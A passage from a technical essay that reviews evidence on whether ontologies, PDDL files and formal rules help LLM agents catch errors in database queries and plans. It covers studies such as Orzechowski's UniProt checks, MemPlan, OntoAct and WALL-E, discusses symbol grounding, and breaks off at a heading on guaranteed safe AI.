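| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Flag, because a city can't have a birth date | Error caught |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flag, because the ontology doesn't declare `population` | False alarm |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | No flag | Error missed |

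The query about Dublin's birth date also returns nothing, so the agent could have noticed that mistake without an ontology. The query about the founders returns a list of real people, and every type in it is right.

### Checking 4,410 answers about proteins

Orzechowski and colleagues used UniProt, a public database of proteins, to measure how often each outcome occurs. They registered their main comparisons before running any test questions. Seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open-weight models, answered 210 test questions three times each, for a total of 4,410 answers. A program scored every answer against a known correct result. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 came with a query that the checker could examine, and about 15.5% of those answers were wrong.

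They compared ontologies from several sources. The curated ontology is the one UniProt publishes, unchanged. A program made the data-derived ontology by recording which classes occur with each property at least five times in the data. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote others from summaries of the data, for less than a dollar each. Some of these summaries replaced the names with meaningless codes so that the model couldn't just recall UniProt's ontology. If cheap ontologies like these were good judges, designers could avoid much of the manual work that went into Cyc. Agents can also refine an ontology themselves, as in *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026).

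The percentages in the table are the measured rates. The other columns show the results of applying these rates to 1,000 answers, 250 of which are wrong. Shares were calculated before rounding.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 47 | 126 | 27% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 21 | 26 | 44% |
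| Model-written ontologies, names hidden | 5.0% | 1.8% | 13 | 14 | 48% |
| No ontology, flag only empty results | 2.5% | 0.1% | 6 | 1 | 89% |

The curated check produces 173 flags, and 126 of them are on correct answers. If someone flagged answers at random, 25% of the flags would be right, so the ontology raises that share by only two points. The odds show why:

odds that a flagged answer is wrong = odds before the check × (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

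Before the check, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 3. A curated flag multiplies those odds by only about 1.1 (18.9/16.8), while a data-derived flag multiplies them by about 2.3. However, the data-derived check misses about 230 of the 250 errors. On the actual answers, the curated flags were right 1.6 percentage points more often than random flags (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 6.3), so the true advantage could be zero.

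Combining the two checks didn't help much. It caught three more wrong answers than the curated check alone, but also flagged 28 more correct ones.

The registered comparisons between ontologies used a different kind of test. The researchers put deliberate faults into correct queries, for example by replacing one property with another, and left 3,630 correct queries unchanged. The curated check's false-alarm rate on the unchanged queries was 8.6 percentage points higher than the data-derived check's and 15.7 points higher than that of the model-written ontologies with hidden names. Its detection rate for swapped classes, properties and other terms was 22.3 points lower than the data-derived check's.

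These faults were much easier to detect than real errors, which usually come with plausible results. Flagging empty results caught 79.2% of the faults with no false alarms, a higher share than any single ontology caught.

The design also favors the data-derived ontology. It comes from the same data that the queries run on, so its domain and range rules can't reject a pattern that is common there. The researchers also chose the swaps using that ontology's record of which terms occur together. When the swapped terms were close in that record, the difference in errors caught shrank to 1.3 points and may be zero. The study is therefore weak evidence that data-derived ontologies are better at finding errors. The curated ontology's false alarms are harder to attribute to the study's design, because the answers it flagged were correct.

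### Why correct answers get flagged

When the curated checks are turned on one layer at a time, nearly all the false alarms come from the domain and range axioms and from requiring the ontology to declare every term. Checks on class membership alone flagged 3.1% of wrong answers and 0.6% of correct ones. Adding domain and range axioms raised the rates to 8.0% and 8.8%, so the checks then flagged correct answers about as often as wrong ones. Requiring every term to be declared brought the rates to the final 18.9% and 16.8%. Disjointness axioms, which catch the error about Dublin's birth date, added no flags.

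Two people then examined 32 false alarms from four databases. They agreed that 17 came from undeclared terms, which the data uses but the ontology omits, and 11 from a closed-world reading. For example, the ontology of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, omits four properties that its data uses at least 15,000 times each. Every correct query that needs one of these properties is flagged.

In the closed-world cases, the checker flagged an error because nobody had recorded the type. An expert-written axiom can work well for inference and still be a poor test because the data is incomplete.

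Some curated ontologies also contradict their own data. UniProt's ontology declares that one property has decimal values, but all 139 of its values in the data are integers. It also allows only one value for five other properties that sometimes have two. The two annotators didn't attribute any of the 32 false alarms to such contradictions, so they seem to be a less common cause. They still undermine the assumption that the ontology is correct and only the agent's answer needs checking.

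The problem was worst in a private database with nearly a billion statements, about 94% of which used identifiers that differed from the ontology's own. The curated check flagged 56% to 73% of the correct answers, depending on the model. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms to the data, it flagged 70% to 85%. Perhaps more of the ontology's axioms applied once the terms were matched.

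Orzechowski and colleagues suggest that publishers compare an ontology with a summary of the data before each release. This is sensible, takes little effort, and would reveal most of the disagreements they found, but it wouldn't make the remaining checks any better at detecting errors.

### Errors with the right types

Asking for the lowest value instead of the highest changes the answer but not its type. Orzechowski and colleagues introduced 245 faults that changed the meaning of a query in ways like this, including some that counted distinct items instead of all items or left out a grouping. The curated, data-derived and hidden-name ontologies caught none of them. One of the other model-written ontologies caught about a quarter, but it also flagged 29% of the correct queries.

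Many real errors were similar. Of 64 wrong answers that the checks missed, the annotators agreed that 21 followed a wrong path through the graph and 13 used a wrong filter or scope. They judged that a type check could catch almost none of the missed errors, even with a perfect ontology.

The same weakness appears in the two-cup task. If a translation drops `(cup-at cup2 hall)` from the goal, the remaining atom still relates a cup to a room. If it drops `(not (gripper-free))` from the effects of `pick`, every argument still has the right type. A check against an ontology that describes only cups, rooms and robots would accept both files.

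### A language model as the judge

A language model has access to the original question, so it can detect a change of meaning. Orzechowski and colleagues used each agent's own model to judge its answers from the question, the query and the results. The judge flagged 40.3% of the wrong answers and 16.2% of the correct ones. With 250 wrong answers in 1,000, it would flag about 101 wrong answers and 122 correct ones. It raised about as many false alarms as the curated ontology but caught twice as many errors.

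Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 did far better on the deliberate faults, catching about 98%, including all 41 changes of meaning they judged. The lower rate on real answers isn't surprising, since several of the agents were weaker models and each was judging a query it had already accepted.

Acting on the judge's flags made the results worse. After a flag, the agent saw the judge's reason and had one chance to revise its answer. These retries fixed 40 wrong answers but made 83 correct ones wrong. The curated check did better, with 28 answers fixed and only five made wrong, even though it had flagged about 480 correct answers. The agents evidently ignored nearly all of its false alarms. The judge's reasons may have been more persuasive because they were about the question itself.

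The ontology contributed little to the 28 repairs. When the researchers kept the same flags but replaced the explanation with a request to re-check the answer, the agents fixed about 20 answers and spoiled about one. The registered comparison found no clear difference between the two messages. Asking the agents to re-check randomly chosen answers might have helped almost as much.

A flag's usefulness also depends on how often the agent is wrong. On 170 UniProt questions written by people, Sonnet got 11.8% right, so most flags, even random ones, fell on wrong answers. The curated check still beat random flags by 8.7 points on those questions, but it had no advantage on similar questions about Rhea.

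### Gains from the Ontology-based Query Check

Earlier results were much more favorable. *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (Allemang and Sequeda, 2024) introduced the Ontology-based Query Check, which checks a query for mistakes and has a language model repair them. Six of its eight rules compare the query with the ontology, and the other two flag queries that return internal identifiers instead of something a person can read.

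In queries over insurance data, GPT-4 often linked claims directly to a policy, but in the ontology, a claim is against a "policy coverage detail", which in turn has a policy. One rule catches this mistake by checking whether the property `against` has the right kind of object. The checker then writes an English sentence explaining the problem, and GPT-4 gets this sentence with the faulty query and tries again. After three failed repairs, the system reports the answer as unknown.

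The test was an insurance benchmark from Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob's *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023). With repairs, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 72.6%. Another 8% of the results were "unknown", and 19.4% were wrong. Answers were scored by comparing query results, so the accuracy figures don't depend on a language model's assessment.

The real improvement is probably smaller than 30 points, however. The 42.9% includes only correct queries that passed the check on the first attempt, so a correct query that was flagged counted as a failure until GPT-4 submitted an acceptable version. The same prompt without any check scored 54.2% in the earlier study, and the gain over that score is about 18 points. False alarms may explain some of the 11-point gap between the two baselines, but Allemang and Sequeda report no false-alarm rate. They also did not test how much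 GPT-4 would improve by simply trying again.

They acknowledge that their rules treat two classes as disjoint unless the ontology makes one a subclass of the other. This is another closed-world reading, which works only if the class hierarchy is complete. Both authors worked for data.world, which includes the check in a commercial product.

Orzechowski and colleagues ran the eight published rules on the UniProt answers, and together the rules flagged 87.8% of the wrong answers and 90.2% of the correct ones. The two output rules are probably the reason, since UniProt answers often consist of identifiers, which an insurance manager wouldn't want to see. The six ontology rules did better, flagging 34.8% of wrong answers and 22.1% of correct ones. An answer they flagged was wrong 6.9 percentage points more often than an answer flagged at random.

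The two studies don't necessarily conflict. GPT-4 often reversed a relation or skipped a step in the insurance data, errors that domain and range rules can detect. If newer models make fewer of these errors, the remaining ones will be harder for the same rules to find. The insurance ontology may also have matched its data more closely than UniProt's does.

The validator in *SPARQL-LLM* (2025), a system for querying scientific databases, has a similarly mixed record. Accuracy fell when Smeros and colleagues removed it. But the validator also reports syntax errors and failed queries, which can be detected without an ontology. On the UniProt answers, its flags were right slightly less often than random flags.

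### Ontologies in the prompt

An ontology can also help before the model answers, if the model reads it as part of its prompt. The largest experiment with business agents is of this kind. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, gave three models 50 tasks in finance, insurance and healthcare, including two sets about Vietnam. Each model did every task three times under four conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. The average scores for Claude Sonnet 4, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

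| What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No information about the industry | 0.58 |
| Plain paragraphs about the industry | 0.83 |
| A structured ontology | 0.77 |
| The ontology, with a quality judge afterwards | 0.80 |

Tuan and Sanyal emphasize the gain from 0.58 to 0.77, and they also found a gain with the other two models. But the correct answers came from the same ontology that some agents had in their prompts, and so did the plain paragraphs given to others. It is unsurprising that agents with either one beat agents with neither. The gains were largest for the Vietnamese tasks, where the models presumably knew least beforehand.

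The scoring is also a problem because Claude Sonnet 4 graded all the answers, including its own, and Tuan and Sanyal didn't check its grades against those of human experts. They cite research in which language-model judges agreed with experts only 64% to 68% of the time on specialist tasks. A grader that looks for the ontology's terms may also score answers higher for repeating them.

Even with these advantages, the structured ontology significantly beat plain English in only one case, when Gemma had to answer in keeping with a job role. On Claude, the two didn't differ significantly on any measure. The ontology also made some answers worse. On a question about the "combined ratio", a common insurance term, Claude scored 0.81 without help, 0.93 with the plain-English paragraphs and 0.50 with the ontology.

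None of this tests an ontology as a judge, because the system doesn't check answers against the ontology. Tuan and Sanyal only propose that check as future work. The quality judge in the last condition scored responses but didn't change them.

*Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (Fitch, 2026) provides better evidence that including an ontology in a prompt helps. Fitch had a model query DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and used a program to compare the results with reference answers. Replacing DBLP's own ontology with a clearer one raised the share of exactly correct results from 56.0% to 81.3% on 1,000 questions.

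Fitch had also revised the benchmark, which makes the comparison less independent. On the original version, the share rose only from 10.7% to 11.3%, while a looser score that allows extra rows rose from 43.0% to 52.9%. Fitch plausibly attributes the low exact scores to the original reference queries. Nearly all of them cut off their results, usually after ten rows and often in no fixed order, so a correct query could easily return different rows. The improvement on the looser score supports the claim that the clearer ontology helped, though probably by less than 25 points.

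Much of this help may come from the English in the ontology. In an earlier study, *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026), Fitch and Kurtz removed parts of an ontology about brain scans and asked models 21 questions. With the full ontology, the best model answered all of them. Without the comments and labels, the best score was 81%, and with meaningless codes in place of names, it was at most 19%. Each score is the best of many settings, so small differences mean little, but the drop to 19% is probably too large to explain this way. The models needed readable names, which a formal reasoner would ignore.

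Some English instructions still work less well than an ontology. Fitch found that an instruction added to fix one query often broke others. For example, when told to match names exactly, the model did the same for venues. Declaring a clear term for each relation caused fewer side effects.

Orzechowski and colleagues also tested putting ontologies in the prompt. Gemma, one of the weaker models, scored 15.7% without an ontology, 44.4% with the curated one and 52.7% with the data-derived one. Sonnet scored about 95% or 96% with either ontology or with none. When the curated ontology was used as both prompt and check, the check caught a smaller share of the wrong answers, probably because a model given the rules makes fewer of the mistakes those rules can detect.

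### From queries to plans

All these experiments concern questions or business tasks, so their error rates may not carry over to planning. Some causes of false alarms should be rarer in PDDL, because a domain must declare every predicate it uses and PDDL already makes the closed-world assumption. Undeclared predicates and open-world readings could still cause false alarms if a designer checks the plan against an ontology from another source, such as a hotel's inventory system.

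A data-derived ontology would have a different weakness. If it came from a log in which the robot had only carried cups to the hall, it could flag the first plan to take one to the garden, even if that plan was good.

Axioms beyond types could catch some of the errors that the database checks missed. OWL can express the rule that a robot holds at most one thing. A closed-world checker could apply this rule to each state of the five-action plan and report an error when the robot is holding both cups. An ordinary OWL reasoner would infer that `cup1` and `cup2` are two names for the same cup, unless the ontology also states that they are different. With that statement, the reasoner would find the contradiction. However, the designer could get the same result without an ontology by testing whether g + h₁ + h₂ is always 1.

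## Which form serves an agent that learns from experience?

A robot that starts work in an unfamiliar house has no expert's file or published ontology describing the house, so it has to collect its own knowledge. Suppose it looks for the second cup in the pantry and doesn't find it. It could store the atom `(searched pantry)` or the sentence "The second cup isn't in the pantry", as the agent on the frozen lake stored sentences about holes.

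Unlike the atom, the sentence depends on retrieval and on how the model reads it, as any free-text fact does. If searching a room has the precondition `(not (searched ?r))`, the atom prevents a classical planner from choosing the pantry again. Stored knowledge can also change the action cost of searching each room, so that the planner tries likely rooms first. The drawback is that if the first search missed the cup because it was behind a jar, the planner will still avoid the pantry until something removes the atom, whereas a model might reconsider the sentence.

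### Planning around unseen objects

Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *MemPlan*, built an agent on this principle for text games in which a player sees only part of the world. Since the agent lacks the complete starting state that a classical planner needs, MemPlan keeps one fixed PDDL domain and writes a new problem file before every move:

1. A small language model, fine-tuned for the purpose, turns the latest observation into atoms. A program discards any that don't fit the domain's predicates and types.
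2. If the goal requires an object that the agent hasn't found, the program adds a placeholder for it in an imaginary room called limbo.
3. The program lists hypotheses about where the object might be and gives each one a cost.
4. It excludes the hypotheses that earlier searches have contradicted.
5. The planner Fast Downward looks for a plan. The agent carries out only the first action, updates its memory and starts again.

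The costs come from confirmed memories. A program measures how similar in meaning the goal and the missing object are to each candidate place and the facts stored about it. The least similar candidate scores 0 and the most similar scores 1. The cost of testing a hypothesis is

cost = 1 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 − score)

A kitchen that scores 0.8 therefore has a cost of 1, and a bathroom that scores 0.2 has a cost of 4. Each ordinary action has a cost of 1, so the kitchen is the better choice unless it is more than three moves further away. The planner favors low-cost plans but isn't guaranteed to find the one with the lowest cost.

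To plan with a guess, the domain includes an action that no player can perform. In simplified form:

```
assume_item_found(object o, room r)
  preconditions:  the agent is in r, o is in limbo,
                  r has not been searched
  effects:        o is in r, r has been searched,
                  total cost rises by the cost of r
```

A plan that uses this action works only if the guess is right. If the agent reaches the room and the object isn't there, the program adds a `searched` atom, which rules out the same guess in later plans.

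Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge that these exclusions are brittle, because one misread observation can permanently rule out the right place. In their tests on household tasks, about 6% of the atoms the small model extracted were wrong. They suggest penalizing doubtful places instead of excluding them.

### How good is the evidence for MemPlan?

Song and Hoehndorf compared MemPlan with six other agents on TextWorld, a collection of text games. The six used the same language model to choose actions but had different memories:

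- the full history of observations and actions
- a running summary
- retrieval of similar past memories
- Reflexion's written lessons from earlier attempts
- memories ranked by recency, importance and relevance
- AriGraph, which connects general facts and past events in a graph

MemPlan got the highest scores. Song and Hoehndorf suggest that memory may work better as constraints and costs for a planner than as extra text for a model.

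They also caution that the comparison covers only seven game instances. The comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because MemPlan, unlike the other agents, has a classical planner, a PDDL domain and a language model fine-tuned on 26,600 examples from cooking and treasure-hunt games. Six of the seven test instances were cooking or treasure-hunt games.

Removing the exclusions from MemPlan lowered its score from 1.00 to 0.64, and the agent repeated 12 failed searches per run. Giving all hypotheses equal costs left the score at 1.00 but increased the number of steps from 31 to 38. Removing the fine-tuned model lowered the score to 0.36.

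Song and Hoehndorf present these figures as averages over 21 runs, but the numbers don't look like averages. Every count is a whole number, and all five scores below 1 are elevenths (0.64 is 7/11 and 0.36 is 4/11). A single run of a game worth 11 points would produce such numbers, but averages over seven different games almost never would.

Their example problem file raises a bigger doubt. It comes from step 5 of a treasure hunt, when all 12 containers are still locked. Yet the starting state includes a map of all 12 rooms, the location of every key and the container that holds the treasure. Song and Hoehndorf describe these facts as memories of what the agent observed, but the agent could hardly have observed them by then. They may come from an earlier run of the same game or from the simulator itself, and either would give MemPlan an unfair advantage. The file also gives every room a cost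 of 1, although the formula always gives the least similar candidate a cost of 6.

The results on household tasks fit this suspicion. MemPlan completed all 134 ALFWorld tasks, averaging 6.9 steps. In *OntoAct*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a different agent on 134 ALFWorld tasks. It averaged 13.5 steps, or 6.7 when they told it where every object was. MemPlan was about as fast as an agent that doesn't have to search. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a difference in the test set-up, but until someone repeats the tests, MemPlan is better treated as a promising design than as evidence that predicates make better memories.

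### When the agent writes its own domain

MemPlan also needs someone to supply its action schemas. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote both PDDL files from what it observed and repaired them after errors from the planner or the game. With o3-mini, this method found the coin in 86% of CoinCollector games and completed 38% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 52% and 5% when the same model chose actions directly. But in Song and Hoehndorf's tests with the newer GPT-5.1, ReAct alone completed 98.5% of ALFWorld tasks.

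Gong and colleagues found that when the model rewrote the problem file, it sometimes dropped a room it had already seen, and once it added a wine bottle it had never seen. It could make the same errors when rewriting a list of sentences. An ordinary program that only adds new atoms, as in MemPlan, wouldn't drop the room, so the memory's accuracy depends on what updates it as well as on its notation.

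Gong and colleagues also reused ten domains from successful CoinCollector games in new games. The agent succeeded in 20 of 30 games with the three complete domains and in 28 of 70 with the seven that lacked a parameter or a precondition. As with translated files, a learned domain that works once may still be faulty.

### Learning from other people's records

Lee and colleagues' agent, OntoAct, learns from records that others have left. The developers first fix a schema, which lists the types of things, the relations between them, the readings an agent can take and the forms a rule can have. A language model then reads the records and proposes facts and rules, citing the records that support them. A program admits only the proposals that fit the schema and pass further checks. For household tasks, at least one recorded success must satisfy all of a rule's conditions, and no recorded success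 may contradict them.

The main test was Tacit-FLE, a set of repair tasks in the factory game Factorio. Each factory has a hidden fault, and the agent has old maintenance logs to learn from. In an example that Lee and colleagues give, a machine had stopped because its storage was empty and no material was arriving, and refilling the storage fixed it. The model turns this incident into a general pattern. When another machine stops, it can propose that this machine's storage has run out, which requires two conditions:

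stock = 0 and inflow = 0

A program marks each condition as true, false or unknown. It refutes the hypothesis if either condition is false and confirms it only if both are true. If the stock is 0 but the inflow is unknown, the hypothesis stays open and the agent can check the inflow. This is an open-world reading because a missing measurement doesn't count as zero.

A repair needs the support of a confirmed hypothesis. If the repair doesn't solve the problem, the program marks that hypothesis as refuted. But this check is less strict than a planner's precondition, because the agent gets only two proposals per turn and the program lets the second through even if it fails the check.

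Lee and colleagues compared OntoAct with their own implementations of other agents, all using GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning. The table gives the share of faults repaired in small, medium and large factories.

| Agent | What it learns from the logs | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoAct | Typed facts and rules | 78.6% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| IfR | Rules in English | 64.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
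| ReAct with retrieval | Nothing, but it reads up to five old records | 39.3% | 52.8% | 40.0% |
| ReAct | Nothing | 39.3% | 52.8% | 45.0% |
| WALL-E | Rules in Python | 10.7% | 36.1% | 37.5% |
| NeSyC | Rules in a logic language | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Methods that used formal rules ranked first and last here, and one that used English rules ranked second. OntoAct also made far fewer failed repairs than IfR, at 1.6 per task in the large factories compared with 17.8.

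Lee and colleagues didn't test OntoAct with parts removed, so the cause of its lead is uncertain. In the medium factories, the true fault was among OntoAct's first three repair candidates in 25 of 36 tasks, compared with ten for WALL-E and four for IfR. These counts include candidates that the program later rejected, so OntoAct made better guesses as well as blocking bad ones. The schema may have helped, since the same team designed both the schema and the benchmark. The schema already had a relation for which storage feeds which machine, and a supply failure is one of the main faults in the test.

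### Rules in Python, logic and English

Lee and colleagues also used Mars, a survival game similar to Minecraft but with altered rules. In some worlds, for example, cows shoot arrows. IfR, from the creators of Mars, has a language model write rules in English from its experience and read them when it plans. NeSyC learns rules in answer set programming and gives them to a solver.

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) learns rules that correct a model's mistakes. The model predicts whether each action will succeed, and a program compares the predictions with what happened. The model then writes rules in English, such as "making an item fails if no table is nearby", and translates them into Python. A program repeatedly picks the rule that corrects the most remaining mistakes. During play, the chosen rules override the model's predictions, and the agent revises any action they reject.

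The selection step counts the wrong predictions that a rule corrects but not the right ones it makes wrong. If the model often predicted that crafting would succeed when it failed, the rule "crafting always fails" would score very well.

The next table shows both teams' results on Mars, averaged over the seven altered worlds. The score is a percentage that gives extra weight to rare achievements. The teams used different setups, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

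| System | Form of the rules | Score, Zhou and colleagues | Score, Lee and colleagues | Score with reasoning, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IfR | English | 6.6 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| WALL-E 1.0 | Python | 8.3 | not tested | not tested |
| WALL-E 2.0 | Python, plus two graphs | 15.3 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| NeSyC | Logic | not tested | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| OntoAct | Typed rules | not tested | 15.9 | 23.0 |

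(Zhou and colleagues report 7.4 for IfR, but that average includes the unaltered world, which their averages for WALL-E leave out.)

Zhou and colleagues attribute part of WALL-E 2.0's lead to its Python rules. They argue that a model may not follow a rule in its prompt, especially one that conflicts with its prior knowledge, whereas code forces it to comply. Their results give this only limited support. The version with Python rules alone beat IfR on score but earned less reward (5.1 points against 5.5). The full system, which adds a graph of what each item requires and another of where things are, reached 6.7. Its advantage in reward therefore came from storing more knowledge, not from storing rules as code.

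IfR beat WALL-E in tests by Lee and colleagues, but they had to reconstruct parts of WALL-E that aren't public. All their agents also learned from the same 200 recorded actions per world, whereas Zhou and colleagues let theirs keep learning during play. When GPT-5.6 Luna was allowed to reason, IfR almost caught up with OntoAct, earning 8.31 points of reward against 8.35, a difference too small to be meaningful with only five games per world. This near tie suggests that a model that reasons more needs less help from formal checks.

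NeSyC's low scores also come from a reconstruction, so they are weak evidence about the original system, but they do show how formal rules can fail. The reconstruction did nothing on 5,325 of its 6,326 turns in the altered worlds, because its solver often couldn't find a plan. In one world, it had learned that a tool was necessary but not which action needed it, so the rule applied to every action. A solver can't disregard a rule that makes every action impossible, but a language model could disregard a sentence that did so, much as the agents in the protein study disregarded most of the ontology's false alarms.

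ALFWorld is now too easy to settle which form better serves an agent that learns from experience. *WALL-E* (2024) reported 95% success with the first version of its method, and Zhou and colleagues reached 98% with the second version. OntoAct completed 132 of 134 tasks (98.5%), the same rate as GPT-5.1 with ReAct.

### Studies that hold more things constant

Lee and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the form of storage in a follow-up analysis of their Mars games. They looked at resource requirements that OntoAct and IfR had both learned correctly, such as how much wood an item needs. OntoAct's model had these requirements in its prompt, yet 70 of its 245 first proposals broke one. The program caught all 70 before the agent acted. Because the model, the facts and the situation were the same, the comparison shows directly that a program applied the requirements more reliably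 than a model that had read them. The model wasn't using its reasoning mode, though, and would probably have made fewer such mistakes with it.

IfR carried out 20 commands out of 107 that broke a requirement it knew. Of these 20, 19 were remaining steps of an earlier plan, which the agent carried out without calling the model again, so they are not clear evidence of a failure to follow English rules. Checking each step against those rules might have prevented them. The mistakes wasted only 20 steps over 35 games, far too few to explain OntoAct's higher score.

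A formal check is also limited to what the agent has learned. OntoAct issued 781 crafting and placement commands, 363 of them without the necessary resources. In all 363 cases, it had no rule about what resources the action required.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, compared eight memories while keeping the model and the surrounding software the same. All eight gave the model text to read. With GPT-4.1-mini, success on ALFWorld ranged from 32.8% to 59.7%, compared with 43.3% without memory. They then kept the best memory and changed only how the agent used it. A small program learned from past successes when to retrieve memories and how many, which raised success to 64.9%.

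That gain is seven tasks out of 134 in a single run, so it could be due to chance. Two other agent frameworks scored 68.7% and 70.2% with the same memory but without the learned program. If the surrounding software alone can change the score by nine or ten points, a gap of that size between two complete systems is weak evidence that one way of storing facts is better.

### Designing a fair comparison

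A fair test would use the same model, the same facts and the same search, and change only the form of storage. WALL-E offers a convenient starting point because it writes each rule in English before translating it into Python. Researchers could check that each pair means the same thing and then run three versions of one agent:

| Version | Rules in the prompt | Who checks each proposed action |
|---|---|---|
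| A | English | Nobody |
| B | English | The same model, which rereads the English rules in a separate request |
| C | English | A program that runs the Python rules |

Comparing A with B would measure the value of checking at all, and comparing B with C would measure the value of the formal version. B and C should give the agent the same feedback and number of retries. The researchers should first test all three on the same saved situations, because agents that play freely soon end up in different situations. They should count the good actions each check blocks as well as the bad ones it misses.

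A similar test would work for a planner. In one version of MemPlan, the `searched` atoms would exclude hypotheses as they do now. In the other, a language model would read "The second cup isn't in the pantry" and decide which hypotheses to remove. The planner would be the same in both.

Some of the stored rules in the test should be wrong, since a model may recover from a bad rule that would stop a solver. The test should also include facts that the predicates chosen in advance can't express, like the chip in the blue cup. Otherwise it would favor predicates.

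The test would need nearly 1,500 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 65%. One pass through the 134 ALFWorld tasks can reliably detect only a difference of about 16 percentage points. Giving every version the same tasks and comparing the results task by task would reduce both numbers.

If B did as well as C, an agent could keep what it learns in English, but it would need an extra request for each action. If C did clearly better, the most important rules would be worth translating, even if everything else the agent learned stayed in English.

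## What does a verified plan prove about the world?

A plan check compares the plan with what the agent has stored about the world, in whatever form. The robot can therefore have a validated plan for the two cups and still fail, perhaps because a guest takes the second cup away or because the camera has mistaken a vase for it. Neither failure is a validator error, since the validator checks the plan only against that stored knowledge.

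We can state exactly what would make its verdict hold in the kitchen. Let read(w) be the set of atoms that are really true in situation w, and let update(s, a) be the state that the file predicts after action a in state s. The file describes an action correctly if

read(the situation after doing a in w) = update(read(w), a)

In words, observing the world after an action gives the same atoms as observing it beforehand and predicting the action's effects. If this holds for every action in the plan, and the agent has the right starting state, then by induction on the steps the goal atoms will be true at the end. The condition fails for `move` when a door is closed, for any action during which a guest moves a cup, and at the first pickup because the mistranslated `pick` is missing an effect. The proof that the robot never holds two cups depends on the same condition.

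Even when a goal atom is true, the outcome may not be what the user wanted. If the robot drops the second cup on the hall floor and the cup breaks, `(cup-at cup2 hall)` is arguably still true.

### How often the robot reads the state correctly

The robot has to find out which atoms are true, usually with a camera and a sensor in the gripper. If it reads each of the nine atoms correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of reading one complete state correctly is 0.99⁹, or about 91%. A seven-action plan has eight states, counting the start, so the chance of reading all of them correctly is 0.99⁷², or 48.5%. Raising that to 95% would take an accuracy of about 99.93% per atom.

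The robot can do better by reading less:

| What the robot reads | Readings | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| All nine atoms, once | 9 | 91.4% |
| All nine atoms in all eight states | 72 | 48.5% |
| Only the preconditions and goal atoms that the validator looks up | 15 | 86.0% |
| The place of the robot and of each cup in all eight states | 24 | 78.6% |

Reading all nine atoms also lets a program use the file to catch misreadings. In every reachable state, the robot is in exactly one room and each cup is in exactly one place. Changing any single atom in one of the 16 reachable states gives a state outside the 16, so a program can notice the error and tell the robot to look again. Misreadings go unnoticed only when together they produce another reachable state, such as when the robot gets both `cup-at` atoms for the same cup wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of an unnoticed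 misreading anywhere in the eight states is about 0.2%.

Real errors are rarely so independent. A vision system derives both atoms from one estimate of which room the cup is in, so a wrong estimate changes both at once and produces a state that is still possible. Comparing each reading with the state predicted from the file would catch many of these errors, but the starting state has no prediction to compare it with. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the reading is wrong or somebody moved the cup. Taking another reading won't help if the system always misidentifies a certain vase as a cup.

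Sentences have the same problem. "The second cup is in the kitchen" comes from the same camera, or from a person who may be wrong. Three short sentences can describe a whole state, which gives the 78.6% in the table's last row, but a formal description could also use just three variables, one for the robot's room and one for the place of each cup. A language model might notice that two stored sentences put the same cup in different rooms, but no rule requires it to check.

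### What gives a symbol its meaning?

People easily forget this gap because `cup-at` seems to be about cups. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code does. Someone who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. He advised giving the procedure a meaningless name such as G0034 and seeing whether anyone is still convinced that it understands.

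The two-cup file passes this test as far as planning goes, since a classical planner doesn't use the meanings of the names. But the test also shows that nothing in the file determines whether it is about cups in a kitchen or cars on a ferry. With different names, the same file describes a ferry that carries two cars, one at a time, from one port to another. `pick` becomes boarding, `gripper-free` becomes an empty deck, and every proof still holds.

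In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who read its output. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese dictionary would find each word defined by more Chinese words, with no link to anything outside the dictionary. Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols to categories that a system learns to recognize through its senses, then combining these symbols to form others. A system that can recognize horses and stripes could learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognize the first zebra it sees.

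For predicates, this means adding axioms doesn't replace sensing. An ontology that makes every cup a container and every container a portable object only relates symbols to other symbols, so somebody still has to build a detector for cups. Harnad's idea of combining symbols does reduce the number of detectors needed. A designer can define `gripper-free` as "holding neither cup" instead of measuring it separately, though the robot then loses one of the cross-checks described above.

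A language model learns from more than dictionary definitions, because people wrote much of its training text about real things such as cups and kitchens. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to give its words meaning. Either way, a planning agent can't determine whether "the second cup is in the kitchen" is true today just by understanding the sentence.

McDermott's warning also applies to stores of sentences. On the frozen lake, the label "facts" made the agent's four guesses look as reliable as its records of the holes it had fallen into.

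### Guaranteed Safe AI

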